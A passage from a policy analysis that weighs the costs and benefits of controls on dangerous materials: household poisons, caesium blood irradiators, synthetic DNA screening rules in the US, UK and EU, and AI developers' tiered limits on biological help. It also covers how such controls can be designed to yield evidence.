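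| Replacement for lawful users | Sometimes a weaker product | X-ray machines | None for much research |

For household chemicals, the result depends mostly on the number of users. Suppose that ten million people a year buy a certain poison for ordinary purposes, and a rule takes five minutes of each buyer's time. If an hour is worth $20, the rule costs nearly $17 million a year, not counting shop staff or inspectors. With losses of $200 million per attack, it has to prevent one attack every 12 years to break even. On Binder's count, a peaceful country with 1 per cent of the world's population would have a CBRN attack or attempt only once every 22 years, and very few of those would do $200 million of damage.

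For ordinary poisons, precaution adds little because the worst case is terrible but limited, and a government can reverse a mistake. All three rules therefore favour light controls, such as training shop staff to recognise and report suspicious purchases, which takes no time from most customers.

Stricter rules make sense for some products. Buyers lose little from a ban if a weaker version does the same job, and European authorities often refused licences for explosives precursors for that reason. Sri Lanka's bans on the most toxic pesticides prevented so many suicides that they were worthwhile even if no terrorist had ever considered using those pesticides.

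### Replacing caesium sources in hospitals

Hospitals irradiate blood before some transfusions so that the donated cells do not attack the patient. Many used machines containing caesium-137, a radioactive material. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Last of Cs-137 irradiators removed from South Carolina* (2026), a thief could use the caesium in a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material. X-ray machines can do the same job and contain no radioactive material.

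Since 2014 the United States has paid owners to replace caesium irradiators. NNSA, the agency that runs the programme, removes the old device free of charge and pays up to half the price of its replacement. Owners have given up, or signed contracts to give up, more than three-quarters of the country's caesium irradiators. The law behind the effort aims to eliminate all blood irradiators that use caesium chloride by the end of 2027 but keeps participation voluntary, according to PolicyRisk's *Acceleration of Replacement of Cesium Blood Irradiation Sources*. In July 2025 the agency's Office of Radiological Security reported 91 per cent progress on blood irradiators. By April 2026, twelve states and Puerto Rico had no caesium irradiators left (ExchangeMonitor, *NNSA removes all cesium-137 irradiators from 13th state*, 2026).

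The cost of replacing an irradiator with an X-ray machine is unusually clear, at about $1 million including disposal. A safety officer quoted in UConn Today's *Irradiator Removal Saves Millions of Dollars While Making Campuses Safer* estimated that disposing of three irradiators would have cost the university's hospital about $580,000 each. The hospital also saved $450,000 to $500,000 when the programme paid half the price of two X-ray machines, so each machine cost roughly that much.

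If a dirty bomb did $1 billion of damage, the replacement would break even if it removed a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody would steal and use the source during the rest of its life. Across 500 devices with 25 years left, that chance per device amounts to an average of one attack every 50 years. The United States has had no such attack, but by the rule of three, 57 years without one cannot rule out a rate of one every 19 years. On this calculation alone, the replacement's expected value could be positive or negative.

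But the calculation overstates the cost. A hospital would eventually have to dispose of the old source and buy a new machine anyway, so the programme mostly brings the expense forward. Hospitals also no longer have to guard the source or vet the people who work near it. The third decision rule therefore supports replacement most clearly, even though nobody expects to switch back. Reversibility matters when a restriction deprives people of something, and here patients still get their treatment.

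The share of devices the programme has removed may overstate how far the risk has fallen. If a thief could choose among the remaining devices, removing three-quarters of the original stock would cut the risk by less than three-quarters. The last owners to switch may also be the least interested in security. Paying them more could be worthwhile, since each remaining device matters more as the number falls.

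### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order DNA with almost any sequence, and they use it to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and industrial products. Some sequences could also help someone make a dangerous pathogen. A supplier can compare each order with the sequences of such pathogens and, if it finds a match, check whether the customer has a legitimate reason for the order. Unlike shops that sell household chemicals, DNA suppliers have relatively few customers and know exactly what each one is buying.

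#### The law in 2026

| | Main instrument | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of November 2026 | Recipients of federal funding for the life sciences |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, though ministers are considering a law |
| European Union | Part of a proposed biotechnology law | Nobody until it is in force |

The White House issued its DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and DNA synthesizers from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding and become ineligible for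 new funding for up to five years.

The biggest change is in enforcement. Earlier US rules relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now test the screening systems, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The bioengineer Drew Endy told *Science* that this was real progress, but that NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the money.

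The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories. An estimated 25 per cent of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding (*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*). Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the whole market. The Senate bill includes audits and fines of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

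In Britain, DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) sets "baseline expectations" for suppliers and customers. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, the guidance calls for suppliers to verify every customer's identity and have customers update their details every 18 months. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reports that in August ministers were considering whether to make screening compulsory.

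The European Commission has included screening in a biotechnology bill, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns for mandatory screening. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares that kind of regulation with voluntary guidance, which is roughly the British approach, and with conditions on EU research funding, which is roughly the American one. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American requirements may spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep their American customers.

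#### What screening costs

*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a cost of £0.95 per gene-length order for checking whether customers are legitimate. The cost is small, but suppliers compete on speed as well as price. A supplier that screens may lose customers to one that does not, as *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* points out. Compulsory screening removes this disadvantage and, according to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), would probably lower the cost of each check through economies of scale.

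Suppose a country's suppliers handle a million gene-length orders a year, so the customer checks cost about £1 million. If a deliberate pandemic would cost £1 trillion, the checks break even by lowering its yearly chance by one in a million. Righetti's central estimate of that chance was 0.15 per cent, so to break even the checks would have to prevent only one such attack in 1,500. If his figures for inclination are 30 times too high, as some of his evidence suggests, they would have to prevent one in 50.

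The case for these checks therefore holds even if the most disputed number is far off. It depends more on how much damage an attack could do. If the average loss were £10 billion, the checks would have to prevent about one attack in 15 to pay for themselves on Righetti's central estimate. On the lower estimate, they would cost more than they saved even if they prevented every attack.

The £1 million also excludes some costs, including those of comparing sequences, delays to researchers and NIST's work. Kevin Esvelt expects the American policy to give institutions' biosafety officers much more work. If the full cost were £20 million a year, screening would have to stop 40 per cent of attacks to justify it at the lower estimate of the attack rate, even if an attack caused a loss of £1 trillion.

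At its present cost, screening is a good choice under expected value and an even better one under precaution. The two rules give different answers about how much further to go. Someone who considered only the worst case might require every buyer to have a licence and delay every order, whereas an expected-value calculation would also count the vaccines that researchers failed to develop as a result.

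### AI developers' limits on biological help

Some AI companies restrict access to knowledge in a similar way. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes Fable as generally available, with strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos. This resembles selling a chemical to the public in a weak form and to licensed buyers in a strong one.

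A safeguard on an AI model is easier to adjust than most controls on materials, because the developer can loosen it without recalling anything or rebuilding a supply chain. This is useful when nobody knows how large the danger is. The safeguard hinders people whose innocent questions the model refuses to answer, and capable researchers who do not belong to an organisation that can apply for access. Its benefit depends on whether an attacker could get the same help elsewhere, and on how much that help matters, a question that trials with novices have not settled.

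FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter from June calling for compulsory DNA screening. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, as did leaders from American DNA manufacturers. Screening protects against misuse of the AI companies' products while others pay for it, so their support alone would be weak evidence that it is worth the cost. The manufacturers' support is stronger evidence because they would have to do the screening.

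### Designing controls that produce evidence

Officials can estimate the value of better evidence. In the example with the reporting duty and the licence, officials who knew the true risk would choose no control if it was low and the licence if it was high. Their average cost would be $3.9 million a year, compared with $9.6 million for the best choice without that knowledge. Knowing the risk would be worth up to $5.7 million a year, nearly three times the cost of the reporting duty. Counting attacks would take far too long to reveal the risk, so a control has to produce other evidence.

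One way to test a control such as staff training is to introduce it in stages. A government can train staff in a randomly chosen half of the country's shops first, then send test buyers to both halves. If untrained staff refuse 50 per cent of suspicious purchases and trained staff refuse 70 per cent, about 75 test purchases in each group, each at a different shop, would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The order has to be random because officials tend to start where they think the danger is greatest, which makes the two groups different from the outset. A phase-in with the same deadlines for every shop leaves no untrained group for comparison.

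The American DNA policy could still produce useful before-and-after figures if NIST tests suppliers before the deadlines as well as after. The Senate bill would go further by creating a "sandbox" for trying out rules and standards. In Britain, DSIT and RAND Europe are surveying suppliers about how they screen while the guidance is still voluntary, and the answers could serve as a baseline if Parliament makes screening compulsory.

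*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets targets for 2030 that researchers could check. More than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Lawful customers should still get genetic material cheaply and without much trouble. The access target matters because a supplier could pass any security test by refusing too many orders.

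Governments also need to keep the data. Usable inspection records were lost after the American chemical security programme lapsed, so the law should specify who will hold such records if a programme ends. The DNA policy's requirement to keep records for at least eight years is a good start, but a researcher following refused customers for ten years would need them for longer. Officials could keep a smaller file for that purpose, replacing names with codes and limiting access to approved researchers.

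An expiry date can force a government to consider the evidence only if the evaluation is done before that date, which did not happen with the chemical programme. A better law would require the evaluation a year before expiry and specify in advance what to measure, such as the share of test orders that suppliers catch, the cost per order and the delay to lawful customers. The American DNA policy calls for a review at least every four years, which is enough time to measure all of these but far too little to measure any effect on attacks.

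If the evaluation is inconclusive, whether a rule continues should depend on the material. A rule on household chemicals could lapse, because it burdens millions of people and a government could restore it after an attack. A rule on dangerous pathogens should continue until evidence shows that it is useless or harmful, because restoring it after a pandemic had begun would be too late.

Governments could also publish how many sales suppliers refuse, but that number is informative only alongside the total number of orders and what happened next. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders, flag 10,000, refuse 100 and refer five to the police. The checks inconvenienced 9,900 customers whom suppliers then cleared, and the 100 refused customers are the ones to follow up. If refusals doubled the next year while orders stayed the same, either the customers or the checks would have changed, and test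 orders could help show which.

Publication carries some risk. Monrad and colleagues also want policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. That condition would allow publishing national totals but not a table of refusals by supplier.
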